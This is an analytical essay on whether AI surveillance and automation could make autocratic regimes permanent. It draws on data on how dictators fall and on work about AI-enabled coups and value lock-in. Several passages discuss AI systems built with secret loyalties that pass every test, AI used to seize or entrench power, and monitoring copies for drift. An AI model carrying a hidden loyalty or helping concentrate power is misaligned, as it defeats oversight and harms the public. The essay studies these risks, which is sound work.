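| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

This count includes coups by any insider, military or civilian. It covers both the 1966 coup in which officers ousted Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, and the 1964 coup in which Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader.

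If surveillance had prevented every uprising and every resignation under public pressure but changed nothing else, 241 of the 303 leaders would still have lost power. The risk of irregular removal would have fallen by a fifth, so the average time until such a removal would have risen by about a quarter, for instance from eight years to ten.

A regime can survive the loss of its leader, however. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. By its definition, Iran has had two regimes since 1925, the monarchy and the Islamic Republic. Each survived a change of leader, and Mojtaba Khamenei's succession this year would not count as a change of regime.

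Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

The risk varies with the type of regime. In military dictatorships, leaders lost power at a rate of 16% to 20% a year, and regimes ended at about 13% a year. Monarchs lost power at about 5% a year, and monarchies ended at about 2%. If these rates stayed constant, the average military regime would last less than eight years and the average monarchy about 50 years. Even the rate at which monarchies ended is nearly thirty times the 0.07% a year that would give a regime even odds of lasting a thousand years.

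A coup can help a regime survive, because it lets insiders remove a leader who is endangering them all. The Soviet regime lasted for 27 years after insiders ousted Khrushchev. Surveillance that made such removals impossible would protect the leader, but could also leave the regime unable to replace a bad one.

### Fewer coups, more revolts

Svolik's totals cover more than sixty years, and the pattern changed during that time. Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* reports an analysis that extended the data to 2012. Revolts accounted for 4% of autocrats' departures during the Cold War, 12% afterwards, and a quarter between 2010 and 2012, the years of the Arab Spring. Coups fell from as many as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s to less than 10%, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*.

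These percentages aren't comparable to Svolik's 68%, because they count only military seizures of power as coups and seem to be shares of all departures, including deaths in office. The trend is still clear, and it fits Frantz and colleagues' finding that protests bring down a growing share of dictatorships. Protest is a bigger threat to today's autocrats than the post-war average suggests, so a tool that suppresses it is more useful to them.

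Coups have declined partly because there are fewer military regimes. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* puts them at 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10% since. In such regimes a coup is an ordinary way to change leaders, almost like a vote of no confidence in a parliament. Coups removed two of the three leaders of the dictatorship that ruled Argentina from 1966 to 1973. Another reason for the decline is that Western governments changed their policies towards autocracies after the Cold War.

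The same shift complicates a statistic that seems to support the fear of lock-in. The typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but for nearly 25 years since then, according to figures from Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright reported by Democracy Digest. They link the increase to digital tools, but part of it probably has nothing to do with technology. If military regimes face a 13% risk of collapse each year and all other autocracies face 4%, a fall in the military share from 38% to 10% would lower the average risk from 7.4% to 4.9%, even though neither type has become safer.

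### How crowds and insiders work together

Svolik's categories overlap, because many dictators fall to a crowd and to their own insiders at once. Svolik's main example of a popular uprising is the fall of Ceaușescu in 1989. The Romanian army at first used force against the protesters, but it refused to continue when protests spread across the country. Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days of the rally in Bucharest. Without that refusal, the uprising might have failed, with many deaths.

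Mass protest can also prompt insiders to remove a leader. Erich Honecker's colleagues removed him as East Germany's leader in October 1989 as protest marches grew. In 1970 Polish troops put down a revolt by shipyard workers, and the party leadership then removed its leader, Władysław Gomułka. In February 2011 Egypt's generals took power from Hosni Mubarak after eighteen days of mass protest. A researcher could reasonably classify any of these as a coup or an uprising.

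The overlap makes surveillance of the public more valuable than the calculation with 241 leaders implies. If surveillance prevents protests, soldiers never have to decide whether to shoot protesters, and ministers have less reason to sacrifice the leader. Some of Svolik's 205 coups would not have happened without public unrest, though nobody knows how many. Insiders can also act without it, as they did when they removed Khrushchev.

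### Why rulers fear their own enforcers

A dictator can't govern alone. Svolik therefore divides the politics of dictatorship into two problems: controlling the public and sharing power with allies. Methods that solve the first problem can worsen the second, because an army strong enough to crush a revolt is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Once a ruler can't survive without soldiers, the soldiers can demand money, independence and influence over policy.

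The Tunisian president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had come to power by deposing his predecessor. He kept his army small and poorly equipped, which reduced the danger of a coup, but he fled the country in January 2011 after weeks of protests. Svolik begins *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, a chapter of the same book, with David Hume's remark that an emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he must have led his guards "like men, by their opinion".

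Choosing the guards is also hard. A security chief who is good at uncovering plots would also be good at organising one, and at sensing when the ruler is about to lose and changing sides in time. A ruler who worries about this will prefer a cousin or a flatterer, and will be less well protected against everyone else. Political economists call this the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

Even agents who never plot can fail the ruler. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models a ruler who depends on a security agency to stop opponents before they organise. It distinguishes two ways the agency can enrich itself. In what the paper calls politics, the agency uses its influence to take a share of what the ruler gains from power. In corruption, it makes money elsewhere, such as from bribes paid by businesses, without reducing the ruler's share.

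In Dragu and Przeworski's model, the ruler is more likely to stay in power when the agency can benefit only through politics and not through corruption, even though somebody else pays for corruption. Both sides are also better off. Dragu and Przeworski conclude that chances for corruption distort the agency's incentives to prevent threats. An intuitive reading is that a security chief who lives off the ruler's power works hard to protect the ruler because he loses everything if the ruler falls. A chief who lives off bribes spends some of his time collecting them, and may also take money from the people he should be watching.

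This is a reason to be careful about using security budgets to measure a regime's strength. In *Strength in Numbers?*, Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) show in another model that when corruption and similar problems get worse, higher security spending can accompany a lower capacity for repression. A government may be spending more because it is getting less for its money.

Local officials also know things that the ruler doesn't. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) calls some protests "ungovernable", meaning that an official can't control them with the tactics available. Often only the official on the spot can tell which ones are. An official who sympathises with the protesters, or has to live among them afterwards, can therefore disobey an order and report that obeying it was impossible.

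### The case that AI solves the ruler's problem

The idea that machines could end this dependence predates today's AI. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) started from the theory that leaders stay in power by rewarding the people whose support they need. If leaders could use automated systems to oppress those people cheaply and reliably, they would not need to reward them and would have a strong incentive to acquire such systems.

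Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) makes the moral version of this argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed the empowerment of authoritarians among the dangers the essay describes. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and in a passage that Truex quotes, Amodei observes that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". AI-enabled autocracies would not have those limits. A ruler would not have to win over AI guards or, in Hume's terms, lead them by their opinion.

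The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools that concern Amodei most: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to individuals over years, and AI that gives strategic advice. The advice matters because it could end the trade-off between loyalty and competence by giving a ruler a brilliant strategist that wouldn't compete for the ruler's job.

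*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what happens when AI surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, planning and cyberattack. It points out that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems could replace all these people and be "singularly loyal", meaning they obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, because machines would do the strikers' work. The ruler could even discard the people who helped seize power.

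They mainly worry that somebody could use such systems to take over a democracy, but the systems would also help an existing dictator stay in power. Dictators have a strong personal reason to want them. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of ousted personalist dictators (those constrained by neither a party nor the army) ended up in exile, in prison or dead, compared with 37% of ousted leaders in dominant-party regimes.

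A ruler who still needs human officials could use AI to watch them more closely. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians can't see everything they think and do. Civil servants can delay an order, leak it or refuse to cooperate. Governments are now collecting more data about their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can use the combined records to find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

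Using AI to watch insiders requires neither robots nor AGI, so it could affect how regimes fall much sooner than an automated army. If a coup needs ten people and each one brings a 5% risk of exposure, the plot has a 60% chance of staying secret. If AI that reads officers' messages and tracks their meetings raises the risk to 20% per person, that chance falls to 11%. At that risk, a three-person plot would still stay secret about half the time. Better surveillance of insiders should therefore make broad conspiracies rarer, while a few people close to the ruler remain a serious danger.

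The base rate of plotters is also higher among insiders than in the whole population, which makes screening them easier for the ruler. Perhaps a few thousand officers and officials could take part in a coup, and the state already has files on all of them. Even a system with many false positives would produce a list short enough for people to check. But a general who learns that a machine has wrongly flagged him as disloyal may decide he has nothing to lose by joining a coup.

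If such surveillance works, it could change the type of regime. Svolik argues that only the threat of removal by his allies effectively stops a dictator from taking their power. If he gets away with this several times, he can become too strong for them to challenge. Saddam Hussein, Muammar Gaddafi and Joseph Stalin all became that strong, and none fell to his inner circle. Foreign troops overthrew Saddam, an uprising overthrew Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

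A ruler nobody can remove should stay in office longer, but his regime may not outlast him. Geddes and colleagues found that in personalist dictatorships leaders and regimes fail at similar rates, because power rarely passes from one leader to another within the same regime. AI that helped turn a party dictatorship into one-man rule could therefore keep the leader in office longer but cause the regime to end sooner.

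### Seeing is not enforcing

In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that autocrats still depend on coercion and that their henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Even if surveillance identified every dissident, a ruler would still need the police to arrest them.

The conduct of the armies of Bangladesh and Syria supports this argument, as does Iran's failure to punish most of the women its cameras caught without a headscarf. But a computer can freeze a bank account, block a train ticket or cut off a phone without a police officer's help, so a state that relies on such penalties has already automated part of its enforcement. It still needs people to drag someone out of a house, guard a prison or clear a square.

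Surveillance also helps a ruler monitor the people who enforce his orders. If a commander reports that a crowd was too large to disperse, live footage lets the ruler check the crowd's size, though it is less useful for checking whether the commander could have dispersed it. Even when surveillance exposes disobedience, the ruler needs other people to punish it. He can have one officer arrested for refusing to shoot, but when a whole army refuses, as in Bangladesh, nobody is left to make the arrests.

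Machines that can use force would remove most of this objection, even without replacing every soldier. Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 soldiers to put down a national uprising, and drones and robots reduce the number to 5,000. The ruler can then pick the 5,000 most loyal soldiers and pay each twenty times as much without raising the total wage bill. They could all come from one region or ethnic group. But each would be harder to replace than an ordinary soldier was before, and could ask for more than money.

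If a regime needed no soldiers at all, henchmen could no longer shirk or defect, and Lian's argument would apply only to whoever gives the machines their orders. The argument is therefore strong for the AI of 2026 but weak for lock-in, which concerns what AI might do decades or centuries from now.

### Engineers, suppliers and officials who resist

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines will need other people to build and run them. Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier argued in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that automation would make autocrats dependent on a few engineers and foreign suppliers.

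A ruler who depends on a few hundred engineers can watch, pay and threaten them more easily than half a million soldiers. But one engineer with the right access might do far more damage than one deserting soldier, by switching off a whole system or handing it to a rival. The engineers may also have skills that would get them good jobs abroad.

Foreign suppliers are a particular concern for poorer autocracies. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) observes that states and their foreign suppliers have the computing power, contracts and technical talent behind surveillance in Africa, while ordinary citizens have none of these and so can't compete. But a government that bought its system abroad depends on a supplier that may stop sending updates, raise the price or share what it knows with another government. Iran bought face recognition from a Russian company, and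 Israeli intelligence used Tehran's own traffic cameras to find Khamenei. China makes much of its own equipment and so has less to fear from suppliers, though its companies still have trouble getting advanced chips.

Gunitsky and Schneier also discuss Zero Trust, a Chinese AI system that searched for corruption among officials. It flagged about 8,700 officials, and the authorities then rolled it back. The system seems to have detected corruption, and the obstacle was the officials it was supposed to monitor.

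That is evidence against a simple reading of Nagawa's argument. A leader who wants to monitor officials needs other officials to hand over the records, install the software and act on the results, and many of them will have something to hide. But the leadership may not have wanted the system to succeed. Rulers often let officials take bribes in return for loyalty. If Dragu and Przeworski are right, that bargain is dangerous to make with the security services, because it weakens the people who are meant to prevent threats. Zero Trust also looked for corruption, not disloyalty, and a leader who feared a coup might have insisted on keeping a system that looked for disloyalty.

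If more capable AI systems could repair themselves, improve their own software and run the factories that make their parts, the ruler would not need many engineers. Ending the dependence on foreign suppliers would take longer, because the most advanced chips come from supply chains that cross many countries. A large state might eventually build everything at home, but a small one would probably have to keep buying from abroad, so its autocracy would last only as long as its supplier allowed.

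Better software would not have saved Zero Trust, because the obstacle was officials' resistance rather than the system's accuracy. Officials can bargain over how closely the ruler watches them until the ruler no longer needs them for other work.

### Could a bureaucracy run without people?

Davidson and colleagues assume that AI could take over the work of the state. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, reject this view. They see a language model as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relations between people, as markets and bureaucracies are. They think it is a mistake to treat large models as agents in the making with motives of their own. In their view, a user who asks a model a question is drawing on the many authors whose writing it was trained on, although it feels like talking to a machine.

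They therefore deny that even AGI would bring a bureaucracy without people. The outcome, they argue, will depend on how imperfect technologies interact with equally imperfect human institutions, and nobody can predict it. They compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which transformed society much more messily than anyone could have foreseen.

In a dictatorship, this would mean that officials keep fighting each other with new tools. Suppose the interior ministry and the army each use a model to summarise threats for the ruler. Each will choose data and instructions that make its rival look unreliable. The ruler gets reports faster but still has to work out which of them to believe.

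This argument seems right about current language models, which people select, instruct and correct at every step. It is less convincing about systems that could do every task a person can, because it depends partly on doubting that such systems are useful to imagine. If an AI system could do an official's whole job, a ruler could replace the two ministries with copies of one system, and the rivalry would end because neither ministry would have anyone left with a career to protect. Calling AI a social technology does not rule this out.

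Part of the argument still holds even then, because somebody has to decide what counts as a threat, which of two goals matters more and when an exception is justified. As long as more than one person has a say in those decisions, there will be factions. The Decoder reports that Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons and AI strategists is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Automation reduces the number of people whose consent the ruler needs, which makes the consent of each remaining person more important.

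### What could still bring down an automated regime

Automating an army would take time. During the change, the generals would still command human soldiers, and they could see that they would soon have no power over the ruler. This would be the best time for them to act, so automating the army to make coups impossible might provoke one.

A ruler might also replace insiders with AI without meeting any resistance. In Svolik's account of how dictators outgrow their allies, each step is small and the allies can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, so they let it pass. A ruler could begin with drones at the border, then automate the palace guard, and then have machines guard the army's weapons. The allies might not think any single step was worth the risk of a coup, and by the last one a coup would be hopeless.

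Automation could also create a new way to lose power. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, which pass every test and later serve someone else. They think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do this, but officials and foreign governments could do it too. Since a whole AI workforce can descend from a few systems, a small act of sabotage could spread to all of it. A traditional coup plotter has to persuade or deceive hundreds of people, but someone who controls the code might need no accomplices, so watching officers' phones would do little to stop them.

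To prevent such coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers. A dictator could protect himself with the same measures, for instance by giving the army and the palace guard software from different companies. But that would bring back the division of power that automation was supposed to end, and the dictator would also have to trust the auditors.

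The machines could also fail even if nobody plots against the regime, because developers cannot yet guarantee that an AI model will do what they intend. Soldiers make different mistakes from one another, but thousands of copies of the same model could make the same mistake at the same time.

If full automation had prevented all the coups, uprisings and resignations under public pressure in Svolik's count, only the 36 assassinations and foreign interventions would remain, or 12% of the total. The same reduction would cut a regime's annual risk of ending from 4% to about 0.5% and raise its expected life from 25 years to about 210. This calculation is rough, because figures for leaders don't transfer neatly to regimes, and it ignores secret loyalties and faulty software. But even in this very favourable case, the risk would be about seven times too high for the regime to have a 50% chance of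 lasting a thousand years.

It also leaves out what happens when the ruler dies. Someone else must then control the machines that obeyed the ruler, and any potential successor has a reason to take control early. A ruler could name an heir in advance, but an heir with access to the machines is the kind of insider that automation was meant to make unnecessary.

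## Arguments about permanence

A regime with a 3% chance of falling each year has a median remaining life of about 23 years. That risk is a little below the 3.7% that Frantz and colleagues found for recent dictatorships. If surveillance removed a fifth of the risk, the median would rise by less than six years. A fifth is roughly the share of irregular removals in Svolik's count that came from uprisings and public pressure to democratise.

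| Annual hazard rate | Median remaining life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1 in 17 trillion |
| 2.4% (a fifth lower) | 28.5 years | 1 in 36 billion |
| 0.3% (ten times lower) | 231 years | 5% |
| One in ten million | 6.9 million years | 99.99% |

To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need to maintain the rate in the last row the whole time.

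The claim that surveillance helps regimes last longer needs different evidence from the claim that it makes them permanent. By comparing enough countries for long enough, researchers could learn whether surveillance lowers a regime's annual risk of collapse from 3% to 2.4%. They could never measure a risk of one in ten million, because if they watched 200 countries for a century, they would probably see no collapses whether the true risk was one in ten million or one in 100,000. Someone arguing for permanence has to instead name every cause that could end the regime and explain why each would stop operating.

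Averages are also a poor guide to extreme cases. If a regime has a 1% chance of finding a technology that cuts its annual risk of collapse to one in ten million, it has about a 0.9% chance of lasting a million years, even if it would otherwise fall within decades.

### Why totalitarian states were short-lived

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the main totalitarian regimes didn't last long, and whether this was inevitable or an accident. Totalitarian regimes try to control almost every area of life. Caplan notes that merely authoritarian rule, which leaves people more room, has been quite durable throughout history.

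Nazi Germany fell after twelve years because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. The Soviet and Chinese regimes were most secure during their worst years, when millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule was still sustainable when it ended, but new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for it.

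Succession was therefore the weak point. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of its slave labourers. The colleagues who replaced him suppressed public discussion of the party's mistakes. But as they aged, the party found it harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead it, and in 1985 it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control.

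Caplan thinks new leaders lost faith mainly because freer countries existed. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and its future leaders might stay loyal for a few generations. But it would also stop learning from abroad, and its neighbours would eventually be strong enough to remove it at little risk.

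A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no neighbours to envy or fear, so it could stagnate safely. A few totalitarian superstates, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could be nearly as stable if none of them liberalised or fell far behind the others.

Caplan expects better surveillance to make dissent easier to root out, but not to make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union already kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to the regime came from sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts. A regime might use brain scans or genetic tests of personality to find such sceptics, and it could postpone the succession problem by extending the leader's life.

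Caplan wrote before AI could read officials' messages in bulk, which might expose some of the sceptics among them. But a ruler also has to act on the information. Mao knew enough about Deng Xiaoping's views to purge him twice but left him alive, and Deng later took power and changed China's course.

Caplan's 5% estimate for a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years changes with the circumstances.

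| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

Caplan's estimate changes by a factor of about three depending on who controls genetic screening, and by a factor of 250 depending on the number of countries. He admits these numbers are guesses, but they show that his argument depends far more on world politics than on technology. The estimates also don't cover most of today's surveillance states. Caplan considers China since Deng authoritarian rather than totalitarian, and thinks authoritarian regimes can safely allow enough foreign contact to keep up with the rest of the world.

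### Four causes of instability

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues examine four things that have destabilised states in the past and ask whether AGI could remove them.

The first is foreign intervention. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no such outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a large enough part of the world could create such a government if it wanted to.

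Researchers disagree about how much ageing and death limit a dictator's time in power. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had found a way to live for ever. That implies he would have had only about a 0.3% chance of losing power each year since 1953. Even at that rate, he would have just a 5% chance of ruling for a thousand years. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagreed with Caplan. Finnveden and colleagues cite Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

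A contributor to the online discussion *Against immortality* replied that the average matters less than the few dictators who might stay in power for a very long time. The two views are compatible, because if 98 of 100 dictators gained two years each and the other two gained a century each, the average gain would still be about four years.

Regimes also usually survive a leader's death in office. *When Dictators Die* finds that most leadership changes create opportunities for regime change, but that deaths in office don't. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, so more regimes may face this kind of succession. The regime's policies may still change after the leader dies, as they did under Khrushchev.

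New technology is the third cause. Agriculture brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would end if a civilisation invented everything important that it could. Finnveden and colleagues think new technologies could stop mattering much earlier, because they are unlikely to help a powerless group defeat a coalition that already dominates the world.

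The last cause is internal rebellion. If machines had replaced the regime's enforcers, no general could withhold his troops, and rebels would have to defeat the machines by force. But if the ruler still had foreign rivals, one of them could arm the rebels or sabotage the machines. So removing one cause often depends on having removed another.

### How machines could preserve a set of aims

A regime that wants its aims to outlast its leaders has to record them, and writing is a poor way to do this. Readers of the Bible, for example, can't ask its writers about technologies they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the aims in an AI that has discussed them at length with the founders and can apply them to new cases. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into software, the founders could store copies of their own minds.

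Digital error correction would protect the stored mind from damage. Suppose a computer keeps several copies of each binary digit and regularly resets them all to the value that most copies hold. If each copy has a 1% chance of changing between checks, the chance of a lasting error at each check is about 0.03% with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way. A calculation of w steps then needs a number of steps proportional to w × log(w), which remains practical even for very long calculations.

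This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also need copies in other parts of the world.

Error correction keeps a stored mind intact, but it can't stop a working mind from changing as it learns. People's values seem to be tied to their habits and beliefs, so new experiences can change those values, and the same may be true of AGI. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose resets. For an important decision, the institution would start up fresh copies of the original mind, tell them the facts in different orders, and let them compare conclusions. It would reset the systems that do everyday work as often as possible, while copies that had learned less watched them for signs of drift.

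In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to Americans being able to ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the constitution meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

After ten thousand years of change, however, Madison's ghost would need a long education to understand the question, and that education could change his mind. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from any argument that made them disagree or doubt. It could halt philosophical research, or even all technological progress. By preventing reflection, it could preserve aims that would make no sense if examined.

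### Surveillance by a dominant institution

Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that could assign an AGI to watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, watching 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. But they cite estimates that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. A 300-fold fall would reduce the cost to about $2.3 trillion a year.

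They doubt that the institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. Ordinary dissent would hardly matter to an institution run by loyal machines.

Surveillance therefore has a different purpose here than in premise 2, where it has to find or deter people who might start a protest. A system that looked only for dangerous weapons and rival armies could ignore what most people said about the government. But the institution might have to stop people from discovering or spreading arguments that could corrupt its own AI systems.

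### Assumptions and confidence

All this assumes that AGI exists, that its developers have solved the alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue the aims they intend), and that one institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. Finnveden and colleagues think a relatively easy version of alignment would be enough. The systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people, and they would only have to share the institution's aims closely enough. They could also be slow and expensive, because the institution would ban competitors. If developers failed even at this, misaligned AI would probably end up in charge, so ordinary politics still wouldn't return.

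Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the right aims, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, since it could stop changing. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens.

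Natural disasters could end a regime over these timescales. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural events have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. That is about one in a million per year, ten times the hazard rate in the last row of the first table. But they argue that the worst asteroid impacts and eruptions kill mostly by blocking sunlight, and that machines with nuclear power or stored energy could keep running in the dark.

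Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, since people may not want it or may fail to agree on it. But they give one reason to expect some kind of stability in the long run. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is 63%. This reasoning applies equally to a permanent democracy, and it holds only if permanent states are possible.

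A regime could achieve permanence in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would need 17 stages to reach a million years and would have about a 17% chance of completing them all. That is much higher than the constant rates in the first table would give. But the annual risk would have to halve at every stage, and no past regime has shown that this can continue for long.

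### Competition and drift

The economist Robin Hanson rejects much of this reasoning in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software "rots" even though it doesn't age. Immortal beings could also still compete with one another. To dominate everyone else, one AI system would probably have to improve so suddenly that nobody could catch up, which Hanson doubts will happen.

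The point about software is weaker than the others. An old program usually stops working because the machines and programs around it have changed, even though its own code hasn't. Error correction and resets could likewise keep an AI mind unchanged, but they wouldn't keep it suited to a changing world. The institution would have to either update it and risk drift, or stop the world from changing.

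In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, takes lock-in seriously but treats it as a weak part of his argument that this could be humanity's most important century. He agrees that technology could remove ageing, generational change and natural disasters as sources of instability, but considers it much less likely to remove competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still face an attack from abroad.

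Karnofsky suggests three ways this competition might end. The first society to automate research could gain a lead over the others equivalent to several centuries of progress within months. The major powers could divide up space and agree not to attack each other. Or defending a settlement could be much easier than attacking it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, similarly concludes that only a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong defensive advantage could stop competition from shaping the future.

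The first possibility depends on how long a leading country could keep its advantage. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that one country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the rest. MacAskill expects AI to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes decisive. If Caplan is right, a locked-in regime would have to coexist with rivals that have similar technology.

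A regime might still last if defence were strong enough. MacAskill points out that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody found a way past them, but that a defensive advantage could last once there were no important weapons left to invent. Rival states could also build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify the other's systems. Neither possibility would help a regime much while weapons and AI were still improving.

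Continued competition could make the far future predictable without preserving any regime's aims. Hanson and Karnofsky both consider a world in which the most productive or aggressive groups crowd out the rest. In such a world, a ruler who wanted to preserve a religion or ideology might have to give it up to survive.

Attempts to prevent lock-in could make it more likely. In his book, MacAskill favours institutions that limit competition and give humanity time to reflect on its values. Hanson warns that an authority strong enough to do this could permanently impose its own values. Caplan gave a similar warning on Econlib in 2008 about using world government to deal with global catastrophes.

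### Leaders who change their minds

Even a ruler with no rivals might not want his rule to be permanent. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could give up power or reconsider his values. He doubts that many would, because people who seize such power are more likely to be narcissistic or cruel, and nobody could force them to listen to criticism. A fanatic with the right technology might even alter his own mind so that no evidence could change his beliefs.

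Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose aims they couldn't change later. A ruler who keeps a way to override the machines can correct his mistakes, but an heir or a plotter who gains access to it can use it too. Leaving no override makes his aims safer, but he has to obey them too.

Copying the ruler would not necessarily solve this. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of the same person could come into conflict, since each might pursue its own happiness. Stalin's copies would agree on many policies but could still fight over who should be in charge.

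Stagnation would make lock-in easier, but it would mean giving up growth and discoveries that the ruler might want, including better medicine. Over billions of years it could also be fatal, because a civilisation that stopped developing too early might never be able to leave the Earth before the ageing sun made the planet uninhabitable. More immediately, a state that stopped inventing things while it still had rivals would fall behind, as Caplan's hermit kingdoms did, so it would have to achieve dominance first.

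### What surveillance contributes

These arguments depend mostly on things surveillance doesn't provide, such as a cure for ageing, an aligned AGI or victory over foreign armies. MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not need surveillance, because most new beings would be AI systems, and the ruler could have them designed to support the regime.

Surveillance could matter more by keeping a regime in power until other technologies arrive. Suppose AGI that could run a state is twenty years away. A regime with a 3% chance of losing power each year has a 54% chance of lasting that long. If surveillance cuts the yearly risk to 2.4%, the chance rises to 62%. This increase could matter enormously for a large country that might come to dominate the world. It would matter much less for a small country, which would still be exposed to foreign pressure when AGI arrived.

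AI surveillance could also ease Caplan's dilemma about contact with freer countries. A regime could let its scientists and officials travel while monitoring whom they met and what they said when they came home. This would do more to keep them from sharing doubts than to keep them from having any. AI that made discoveries at home might help more, because the regime would have less need to send people abroad.

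Surveillance may preserve a regime's values or only its office-holders, depending on who controls the system. It can slow changes in values that start among the public, and it can help a leader find officials who disagree with him. But a new leader with different aims normally takes over the surveillance along with the office. The KGB, the Soviet security service, worked under Gorbachev for six years while he loosened the system it existed to protect. Its chairman joined a coup against him in August 1991, which collapsed within three days.
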